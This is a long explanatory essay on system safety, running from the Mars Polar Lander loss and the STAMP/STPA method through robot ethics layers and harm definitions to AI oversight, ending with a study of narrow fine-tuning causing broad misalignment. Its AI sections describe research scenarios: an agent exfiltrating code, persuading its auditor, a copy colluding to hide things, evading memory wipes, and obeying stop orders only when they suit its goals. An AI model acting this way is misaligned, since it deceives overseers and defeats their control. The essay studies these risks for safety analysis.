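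The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate. Although the lander had sent no data during its descent, the board wrote in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that there was "little doubt" that the probable cause was the engines shutting down while the lander was still above the ground.

### A false signal from the legs

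The lander came down on a parachute, then dropped it and used engines for the last part of the descent. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. Nancy Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, explains that the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over. A signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The descent probably went like this:

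1. While the lander was on its parachute, its legs sprang open. The movement made at least one sensor give a brief false touchdown signal. Engineers knew from tests that the sensors did this.
2. The software was already reading the sensors 100 times a second, to keep the processor's workload constant, although it wasn't supposed to act on the readings yet. When two readings in a row showed touchdown, it set a flag, a stored yes-or-no value, to "yes" for that leg.
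3. The false signal ended, but nothing in the program changed the flag back to "no".
4. At 40 meters above the surface, the software began to act on the sensors. It first checked for faulty ones by looking for any that showed touchdown at that moment. None did, so they all passed.
5. The flag still said "yes", so the software shut down the engines.

The lander was then descending at about 13 meters per second. Gravity on Mars accelerates a falling object by about 3.7 meters per second every second, so after another 40 meters the lander's speed would have been

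√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 meters per second,

or about 80 kilometers per hour. Its designers had intended it to land at 2.4 meters per second.

This is the leading explanation, but nobody has proved it. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other causes the board found plausible, such as a tiny meteoroid damaging the heat shield. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* reports that a separate review team judged an early shutdown almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its engines. The software flaw is therefore well established, but nobody knows whether the lander survived long enough for it to matter.

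On this account, no part of the lander failed by its own specification. The legs opened, the engines stopped on command, and the sensors behaved as they had in tests. The software is a less clear case, because JPL's board wrote that it did not behave as intended. The engineers had wanted it to ignore the sensors until the lander was near the surface. But the programmers' requirements didn't mention false signals from the legs opening, and the program met those requirements. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans required a check that brief false signals were harmless.

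A full test of the legs opening could have exposed the problem. The engineers ran one, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and they didn't repeat the test after fixing the wiring.

Experts had identified this danger before the landing. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. Their fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a failure to its possible causes, included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, then described how it had designed and tested the software. This satisfied the experts, although it covered only a single component.

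### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses such cases to argue that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause the losses people want to prevent. An elevator that often won't move is unreliable but fairly safe. The lander's software was reliable but unsafe, because it would have shut the engines down early on any descent when a leg gave a long enough false signal.

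Engineers traditionally protect against unreliable parts by adding spares. This works for parts that wear out, because two pumps rarely fail at the same time. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same design errors. When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, its main and backup guidance computers both received a number too large to handle. As Leveson recounts, both shut down as designed, and the rocket broke up.

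Spare sensors could also have made things worse on the lander. Suppose each leg had a 50% chance of giving a false signal long enough to set its flag, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag being set, which was enough to cause an early shutdown, would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the software had required signals from all three legs, that chance would have been only 12.5%, but a single dead sensor, or one leg hanging over a hollow, could have kept the engines running after touchdown. Choosing between these rules requires knowing what each mistake would do to the lander, as well as how reliable the sensors are.

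Leveson examined five spacecraft losses from 1996 to 1999 and found that all of them involved software doing the wrong thing rather than ceasing to work. She wrote that in most of them, the parts operated as specified but their combination was disastrous. This shows that such accidents happen, but not how often, because she selected losses that involved software. A study of accidents also leaves out systems that were built from well-specified parts and never had an accident.

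Her alternative to counting broken parts is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organization, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a "process model", its representation of the process's state. Accidents happen when the commands no longer keep the system within its safety constraints, and a mistaken process model is enough to cause that even if every part works.

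On the lander, the flag was part of the software's process model, and it wrongly indicated that a leg was on the ground while the lander was hanging from a parachute. STAMP also covers the people who built the lander, since JPL controlled its contractor, Lockheed Martin, through requirements and reviews and learned about the work from reports and tests. The project had about half the budget of an earlier Mars lander. To save money, JPL managed it with a small team and relied heavily on Lockheed Martin's managers, which left JPL's line managers with essentially no view of the project.

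### Four steps of analysis

Engineers use STAMP to anticipate accidents through a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps, which can be applied to the lander.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, here the loss of the lander, and the hazards that could lead to them, which include hitting the ground too fast and tipping over. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. The engines must run until touchdown so that the lander doesn't hit the ground too fast, and they must stop within 50 milliseconds after touchdown so that it doesn't tip over.

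The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. The software commands the engines and receives feedback from the leg sensors and from a radar that measures altitude. The flight team on Earth is normally above the software in this diagram, but during the descent the team could neither send commands nor receive data, so it could not correct any mistake the software made.

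**Unsafe commands.** Next, the analyst asks four questions about each command. The answers for the engine shutdown command are as follows.

| How the command could be unsafe | On the lander | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The engines keep running after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The engines stop above the surface | The lander falls |
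| It comes at the wrong time | The engines stop more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | The lander may tip over |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The engines stop and then restart on the ground | The lander may tip over |

Finally, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe command might occur. The software could stop the engines above the surface if its process model wrongly indicated touchdown. A false sensor signal could cause that error, so the analyst needs to ask when sensors give false signals and what the software does with them. The mechanical engineers could answer the first question and the programmers the second.

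It's easy to find the right scenario for an accident that has already happened. JPL's experts also found the first half of this scenario with an older method, the fault tree, and were satisfied with what Lockheed Martin told them. STPA might have led them to ask for better evidence, because it requires the analyst to trace the feedback from the sensor to the command. But it wouldn't have forced anyone to repeat the test with the wiring corrected.

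### A missing assumption

Many engineers assure parts separately, and they can explain the lander differently. In their view, safety can be divided among the parts if each part has an assume-guarantee contract. A contract (A, G) requires the part to deliver the guarantee G in any surroundings where the assumption A is true. To join two parts, an engineer checks that whatever one assumes follows from what the other guarantees.

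For the lander, the contracts might have said:

- **The sensor guarantees** that, once the legs have finished opening, it shows touchdown only if the leg is on the ground.
- **The software assumes** that whenever the sensor shows touchdown twice in a row, the leg is on the ground.
- **The software guarantees** that the engines stop only after touchdown.

The software assumes that the sensors are right even while the legs are opening, which the sensor's contract doesn't guarantee. A reviewer could find this gap by comparing two sentences, the assumption and the guarantee, without reading the program or simulating a landing. If the software set all the flags to "no" at 40 meters, it would need to assume only that the sensors were right from then on, which the contract already guarantees. The programmers could make this change without involving the people who built the legs, just as Dijkstra's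 mathematicians could replace the proof of a lemma.

Carmakers work in roughly this way. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, a supplier can develop a brake controller before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker has to confirm that its car meets those assumptions. In aviation, the US regulator has allowed suppliers since 2004 to reuse some of the evidence for a software component from one airplane to the next. In *Modular Certification* (2002), a report for NASA, the computer scientist John Rushby proposed extending assume-guarantee reasoning to this kind of approval. He required contracts to cover what a part does when something goes wrong as well as when everything works. But regulators still approve the finished airplane, and its manufacturer has to show that the component is suitable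 for that airplane.

Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer made a similar argument about Ariane 5 in *Put it in the contract* (1997). The rocket's guidance software came from the slower-climbing Ariane 4, on which a value related to sideways speed could never exceed 32,767. The programmers had relied on this limit without stating it in the code, and Ariane 5 exceeded it within a minute of launch. Jézéquel and Meyer thought an explicit contract would have alerted the people who reused the software. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, replied that a contract would have helped only if somebody had checked it against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project had not done.

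The Boeing 737 MAX had the same weakness. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the new airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two fatal crashes followed. A contract could have recorded those differences, but Boeing would still have needed a reason to look for them.

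The accident seems better explained by an assumption nobody wrote down than by the lander's safety being indivisible. The engineers knew about the false signals, and the programmers knew when the software started reading the sensors. Anyone who put these facts together could have written the assumption down, but neither group had much reason to. An engineer who believed the software ignored false signals high above the ground would have thought them harmless, and a programmer who trusted the sensors would have seen no harm in reading them early.

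Researchers could test this more generally with a set of past accidents. They could give one group of reviewers only the documents describing each part and its interfaces, as they stood before the accident, and give another group the design of the whole system. If the first group found nearly as many of the fatal assumptions as the second, safety would be mostly a matter of good interfaces. Researchers could also check whether new accidents break the same kinds of assumption as old ones. If they do, engineers can eventually put the important kinds on a checklist. If each accident involves a kind that nobody had listed, interface contracts will always omit the assumption behind the next accident. Cryptographers' rules about timing had this kind of gap because they did not account for speculative execution.

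The two sides are closer in practice than this makes them sound. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the book that contains her chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, Leveson also wants teams to build their subsystems independently, but only after they analyze the hazards of the whole system and derive each team's requirements from those. She also wants them to record the assumptions behind the analysis, because safe designs often become unsafe when a later change violates one. A contract is a good place to record these assumptions. The two sides disagree about whether people can write adequate contracts by studying only the parts, and the lander suggests that at least one person needs to study the whole. Even then, some properties, such as the secrecy of the two offices' memos, can fail when every part keeps to its contract.

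### Whether a model can be safe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this way of thinking to AI in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Developers often test a language model by itself and call it safe if it refuses harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model can't observe. One of their main examples is phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A criminal can ask the model for an ordinary office email telling staff to read a new policy, then add a link to a fake login page.

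"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" compares trying to build an AI model that can't be misused to trying to build a computer that can't be used for anything bad. It recommends putting most defenses outside the model. Against phishing, for example, an email service can check the sender and the link, and a browser can warn about the fake page, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Their argument is strong for text that a person takes away and uses, but weaker for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs or browsing the web. A company that deploys an agent decides what the agent can access, so it controls much of the context. But a model's tendencies also carry over from one use to the next. If a model tends to delete files it wasn't asked to touch, every company that uses it as an agent needs to know. Like the false signal from the lander's legs, this tendency doesn't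 make every system that includes it unsafe, but the model's contract should mention it.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) analyzed a hypothetical agent of this kind, which an AI company uses for research but doesn't know whether to trust. The agent can read and change confidential code and use the web. Other programs and a human auditor check its work. Mylius focused on one danger, that the agent would send the code to outsiders, and applied the four questions to each command in the system.

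Some of the scenarios he found involve no broken component. In one, the security team notices that the agent has tried to send out code but delays shutting it down because the company urgently wants its research finished. The detector has worked, and the team is able to act but lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve something suspicious. This requires both a channel for the agent to address the auditor and an auditor it can persuade. Reviewing the software would reveal the channel, but it might take an interview with the auditor to reveal that they can be persuaded.

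In another scenario, the company clears the agent's memory between tasks so that the agent can't carry out a long plan. If the command doesn't clear everything and nothing checks the result, the system goes on as if the agent had forgotten everything. This closely resembles the problem with the lander's flag, where information from an earlier stage persisted into a later one and nobody had arranged to check for it.

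The company in this example also uses a second copy of the agent to look for suspicious work. This may help, but the copy, like Ariane's backup, could fail in the same way as the original. If training has given the agent a tendency to hide something, the copy probably has the same tendency and might help the agent hide it.

Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods might miss. He compared his results with a published outline of a safety argument for the same scenario, but acknowledged that finding gaps in the outline doesn't show much, because its authors had not meant it to be complete. He also said that other systematic methods might find the same causes. His analysis covered one danger in a hypothetical system, and only the period after the company had started using it. He recommended that AI companies try STPA on a real system and record what it costs.

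Evidence from ordinary software suggests that the analysis could take only modest effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. Google was reporting on its own systems and knew about the incidents. For AI, the number of questions could be a bigger obstacle. A system with 24 commands produces 96 questions, each of which can lead to several scenarios. Mylius suggests that language models could do some of this work, though someone would then have to check for omissions.

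### Losing control of an AI system

Barrett and colleagues used STAMP for a different purpose, to organize the many things researchers mean by "loss of control" over AI. Some mean a sudden escape by a very capable system, and others mean that people gradually become too dependent on AI to change course. STAMP treats every accident as a loss of control, so Barrett and colleagues went through the parts of a control loop and asked how an AI system could undermine each one.

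In one of their examples, operators can order an AI system to stop. The operators assume it has the goals its designers intended, but training has given it different ones, and it obeys only orders that don't interfere with those goals. The stop command may work in every test and fail when the operators need it. The operators' process model of the software is wrong, as the lander software's model of the legs was. Barrett and colleagues also expect commands that come too late or end too soon to be a particular problem with systems that act much faster than people.

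They argue that the method may suit AI because engineers have long used it on systems that include people, who can also deceive and pursue their own ends. They point out that a chief executive manages thousands of people who together know far more than she does. They concede that AI systems may differ from people in how fast they work and how widely they can deceive. The comparison also seems to overstate how well the method would suit AI, because employees have limited time, disagree with each other and can report a colleague.

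The study covers one simple loop, in which people control a system containing AI while it is in use. It leaves out groups of AI agents acting together, systems that improve themselves, and managers or regulators as separate controllers. It doesn't compare STPA with other methods or claim to find every hazard. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for a system more intelligent than people. They suggest that if no arrangement of controls could contain such a system, trying to draw one might at least persuade its designers not to build it.

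Kroll and colleagues are more critical of how AI companies approach safety. Their title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, and to the "area under the curve", or AUC, a common score for classifiers. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Kroll and colleagues argue that no score of this kind can establish that a system is safe, because it describes a component.

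One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated each patient's need from the cost of their treatment. But black patients received less expensive care than equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill black patients were. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this. Kroll and colleagues add that greater accuracy can even increase harm, as when better face recognition makes an abusive surveillance system more effective.

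They object in particular to companies that leave safety to filters and guard models and treat good test results as a substitute for managing the whole system. They consider these components useful within a wider effort. Their remedies are mostly organizational, such as giving critics real influence over decisions and agreeing in advance which findings will delay a product. They warn that appointing an official critic has little effect if everyone regards the criticism as a formality.

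The paper reviews earlier disasters and research and reports no new experiment. It also dismisses discussion of catastrophes caused by hypothetical future AI as a distraction, so it doesn't address much of what worries Barrett and colleagues. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for being safe. They also consider it an open question whether the method will work well for AI, partly because developers specify much of an AI system's behavior through examples instead of written procedures.

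That difference matters for contracts as well as for STPA. The lander's engineers could open the legs several times, see the false signal and describe it in a sentence. A developer can test a language model on thousands of requests and report how often it responds badly, but that rate holds only for similar requests. A customer who treated it as a guarantee would have to assume that its own users will make requests like those in the test, and someone trying to misuse the model will deliberately make different ones.

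## Robots with a separate ethics layer

Roboticists have built ethical checkers that sit between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the motors or weapons that carry them out. A checker can block an action or substitute another. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor applies rules, while Alan Winfield's consequence engine simulates what each possible action would lead to. Mars Polar Lander had no comparable check on its software's order to stop the engines. A small program that compared the order with the radar's altitude reading might have blocked it.

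### A veto by rule

Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an armed drone. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. For the demonstration, the drone's main controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, and the governor dealt with each proposal in four steps:

1. It turned sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target was inside the permitted zone or close to a cultural landmark.
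2. It compared these statements with a list of prohibitions, many of them from the laws of war. If any prohibition applied, it blocked the attack and reported which one.
3. It looked for an order that required the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocked the attack if it found none.
4. It searched the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would do the least damage to bystanders and buildings. If even that was too much for a target of that importance, it blocked the attack.

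In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

The governor can apply its rules easily because other parts of the drone have already identified the target. If the drone's camera system misidentifies a group of farmers as soldiers, the governor receives that description, and its rules may not prohibit an attack. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of their research.

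The last step is closer to prediction than to following a rule. The governor estimated damage by drawing circles around the point of impact. For one bomb, the radius was 500 feet for buildings and 2,000 feet for civilians. So even this design had a world model, though a very crude one, since a circle doesn't show whether the convoy is carrying chlorine or is on the only road to the hospital.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had received little feedback on the project and didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use it. In an interview with the robotics website Robohub, he said his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

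### Simulating each action first

The robot in *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) simulated the consequences of each possible action, including how anyone nearby would move. If every action left the person equally safe, the robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person, even if that meant risking a collision.

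They tested this with a second robot in place of a person. It headed straight for a "hole", a marked square on the floor that it couldn't detect. The rescuer moved into its path, which triggered the other robot's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole. Winfield (2014) reported on his blog that the rescuer succeeded every time.

The researchers then added another robot, so that two were heading for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The rescuer had enough time to save one, but it sometimes started toward one robot, detected the other and turned toward that one instead, and by then it was too late to save either.

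The rescuer saved 22 of the 66 robots. If it had chosen one at random at the start of each run and kept to that choice, it would probably have saved at least 33. Winfield had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such rules. But a rule about whom to save might not have solved the problem, because an ethicist could reasonably have said that either would do, and the rescuer would still have gone back and forth. It needed a rule for keeping to a choice, and only someone who knew how often the software reconsidered would have thought of that. A reader of the blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had given his fictional robots such a rule. When faced with two equally bad outcomes, they chose at random and didn't reconsider.

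In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield described his robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning based on the results of actions. He thought it would be much harder to build a robot that followed duties or had virtues. Arkin's drone followed duties, but only ones its designers could express as facts about a target and a map.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a formal check of a consequence engine. A program examined the possible behavior of a model of the engine and confirmed that it chose actions that kept people out of danger whenever it could. The check assumed that someone else had already decided whose safety and which kinds of harm should come first.

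### One changed line

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst developed the idea into an "Ethical Layer" that engineers could add to a robot's existing controller. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which the layer enabled a humanoid robot to keep another robot from harm. Vanderelst and Winfield then showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) how easily someone could adapt the same layer for other purposes.

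Their experiment was a simple guessing game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. A robot standing in for a person walked toward one of them without knowing which was right. Its assistant, another robot, did know. About once a second, the assistant's Ethical Layer listed five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, then gave each robot's final position a score,

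q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance in meters from the wrong button. A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a meter away scores almost 1. The layer then chose the action with the highest total, and a single line of code determined what the total was:

| Total | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Pointed to the right button if the person was heading for the wrong one |
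| The assistant's own score | Went to the right button itself and ignored the person |
| Minus the person's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the person was heading for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone can't prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that governments need to regulate them. They considered having robots check their ethical rules with a secure server before operating, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer.

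The "person" in the experiment always went wherever the assistant pointed, so the results don't show how easily a robot could mislead real people. Like Hydra's scheduler, the Ethical Layer separated policy from mechanism. Little of the layer was about ethics, because most of the work went into the mechanism, which predicted what would happen and was just as useful for cheating the person as for helping. Keeping the policy in one line also lets an inspector read what the robot is trying to achieve.

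### The case against a small judge

In both designs, one part of the robot proposes actions and another judges them. Developers would like the judge to be small, so that they can inspect it thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The full-understanding argument is that a small judge can't do the job:

1. To block harmful actions and allow the rest, the judge has to tell them apart.
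2. Whether an action is harmful usually depends on its consequences in the circumstances.
3. Predicting those consequences requires a world model.
4. If the actor has a better world model than the judge, some of its actions will cause harm in ways the judge can't predict.
5. The judge will therefore miss some harms unless its world model is about as good as the actor's, in which case it is no longer small.

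A hospital robot might propose propping open a fire door to deliver meals faster. An ethics layer that can predict only collisions would approve the plan, because nobody is standing near the door.

*Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates part of the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learned that its spare battery was in a room with a time bomb. The battery was on a wagon, so R1 pulled the wagon out. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along.

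The designers built R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its plans. It had just proved that pulling out the wagon wouldn't change the color of the walls when the bomb went off. They built the next robot, R2D1, to ignore irrelevant side effects. It was still outside the room, listing thousands of things to ignore, when the bomb went off.

A separate judge would have helped R1 only if it could work out that the bomb would move with the wagon. The other two robots show that it would also have to find the relevant facts quickly. Dennett pointed out that even making a sandwich depends on facts people never think about, such as the fact that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He had in mind robots that reason by explicit deduction. Language models have since learned many such facts from text, so a judge built from one would probably spot the problem with the bomb. This doesn't refute the argument,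 because a language model isn't a small component.

A good world model may not be enough either. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair wants to rescue his mother from a burning building. He has a device called an Outcome Pump, which makes any outcome he specifies more likely. He asks for his mother to get as far as possible from the center of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction leaves other disasters he hasn't thought to exclude, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

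In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that his point was how complicated human values are, not whether an AI could understand them. A judge could correctly predict that the explosion would kill the mother and still allow it if its standard of harm didn't include her death. So the judge needs both a world model and an adequate standard of harm.

The essay's argument is weaker against a judge than against a wish. The pump searches every possible future for the one that best fits the man's words, so it is likely to find any mistake in them. A judge that reviews a delivery robot's ordinary plans will rarely see one as extreme as blowing up a building. However, the pump also has a "regret button" and avoids futures in which the man presses it, so it can select one in which a burning beam falls on him before he reaches the button. Something similar could happen if developers trained an actor to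 get its proposals past the judge, because the training would reward harmful actions that the judge failed to recognize along with harmless ones.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

A judge also needs a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave one based on a common account in philosophy, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compared what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If U is a measure of how well off the person is, the harm is

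max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

averaged over what might have happened under the default. The benefit is the same with the two terms reversed.

Suppose half the people with a disease survive without treatment, and two drugs each raise the survival rate to 80%. Drug A cures some of the people who would have died and has no effect on the rest. Drug B cures more of the people who would have died but kills some who would have survived without it.

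| Out of 100 patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived anyway, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died anyway, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Killed by the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Total who survive | 80 | 80 |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, Drug A has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while Drug B has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and both give a 0.8 chance of survival, so an AI system that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either. To make the system avoid causing harm, Richens and colleagues subtracted a penalty of λ times the expected harm from each drug's score. At λ = 1, Drug A still scores 0.8, but Drug B's score falls to 0.7.

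A clinical trial can't distinguish the drugs, however many patients it includes, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. In the trial, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with the drug. These figures are consistent with the drug killing nobody who would have lived untreated, and also with it killing 20 such patients in every 100 treated. To narrow the range, doctors need a causal model of how the drug works. If they learn that Drug B's 20 deaths come from an allergy unrelated to the disease, they can infer that about half of those patients would have lived without it.

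A developer might try to avoid the need for a causal model by training the system to count a death after Drug B as worse than a death after Drug A. This works until circumstances change. Suppose a new strain of the disease makes Drug A kill some patients and Drug B harmless, with survival still at 80% for both. The system will still choose Drug A. Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes will favor needless harm after some change of this kind, even if the developer retrains the system on new data. The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

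They also applied their definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on trial data. Reducing the dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

Critics have questioned whether anyone should make decisions this way. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that policymakers who optimize for counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. If Drug B saved 42 people instead of 40, 82 would survive, but at λ = 1 it would score 0.72, less than Drug A's 0.8. A doctor who chose Drug A would lose two more patients in every hundred. The paper also objects that the decision rests on quantities nobody can verify. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a reply to Richens and colleagues' paper of nearly the same title, points out that a doctor prescribing antibiotics can't know beforehand whether they will harm the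 particular patient.

These are good reasons not to treat λ as a technical setting. It determines how many extra deaths a hospital will accept to avoid causing any itself. Choosing the default is also a moral decision. Withholding Drug A harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but it harms 30 people in every hundred if Drug A is the standard treatment. Someone has to choose the default before a causal model can supply these figures.

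### Where a small judge is enough

Checking an action can be much easier than choosing one. A beginner at chess can tell whether a grandmaster's move is legal, but not whether it will lose the game. A small judge can likewise enforce rules that somebody can state exactly, such as a ban on an airline's AI agent refunding a ticket after 24 hours. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes tests of simple programs that enforce such rules on AI agents. Without the programs, between 20% and 78% of the agents' attempts at a task broke at least one rule. The programs prevented all these violations, and the agents did at least as well at their tasks.

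The argument's fourth step also leaves out a cautious option, which is for the judge to block any action whose consequences it can't predict. The hospital could restrict its robot to a fixed list of corridors and elevators. The judge would then stop the robot from propping open the fire door, even without any information about why that was dangerous. But it would also stop the robot from taking a safe detour around a wet floor.

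*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program sometimes can't block every forbidden output without also blocking permitted ones. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in a finite time, whether an output violates it. If a language model can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The result doesn't show how often this would matter in practice, since nearly all of those permitted outputs might be texts that nobody would want.

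How cautious an ethics layer can safely be depends on what happens when it blocks an action. When Arkin's governor blocked an attack, the simulated drone carried on with its mission. But a rescue robot that stands still may let someone fall into a hole. Driving carries a similar risk, because stopping suddenly on a highway can cause a crash.

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), a guardrail trained on long-term consequences failed in 19% of runs of a driving task, compared with 56% for a short-sighted one. With access to privileged information, the failure rates were 13% and 16%, so in this task better information made up for most of the lack of foresight.

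So the full-understanding argument supports only the claim that a judge needs to know roughly as much about the situation as the actor does if it has to catch harms that nobody has described in advance and blocking too much is also harmful. The judge can still be a separate component, and it doesn't need the actor's skill at carrying out actions.

### A judge with a full world model

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a judge of this kind, called a Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It has no goals in the world. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and a guardrail blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit that people have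 set.

Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the judge must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. He accepts that it needs a full world model but wants to keep that model separate from any goals. In Mylius's analysis, a second copy of an untrustworthy agent might help the first copy hide something. Bengio hopes that a system with no goals would have no reason to help.

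His team set out how to train such a system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Developers may train the predictor to answer questions about the consequences of an action, but they may not reward it for the consequences of its own answers. A weather forecaster rewarded for keeping people off the roads, for example, could learn to exaggerate storms. The separate guardrail is responsible for avoiding unsafe actions. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, describes a mathematical argument that this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions hold. However, even an honest predictor can be mistaken, and someone would have to show that the conditions hold for a real system.

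The Scientist AI is still mainly a research program. Canada and Germany agreed in September 2026 to provide 300 million Canadian dollars for its next phase (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but adds that the predictor would need independent verification and operational controls.

The proposal separates prediction from evaluation, much as the Ethical Layer does, so it has the same weakness. Someone who obtained the predictor could ask which action was most likely to cause harm and then take it. People also still have to decide which harms to ask about. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it seems impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case.

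The guardrail's limit may also fail to compose. Suppose a company allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone, and its agents take 10,000 actions, each just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious injury is about

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Each of those decisions would have followed the rule. To limit the total risk, the company would have to keep a running total across all its agents, as the Census Bureau did for privacy.

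## Language models: trained-in values and attached safeguards

The robots' ethics layers were ordinary programs, so their designers could decide what went into each part, but nobody lays out the inside of a language model this way. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and the model picks up most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers and polite refusals, and customers can often fine-tune it again for their own work. Both stages adjust the same numbers, called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A safeguard classifier, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs without changing its parameters. A developer can try to train good conduct into a model, attach a safeguard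 to it, or do both.

### Six thousand flawed programs

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests.

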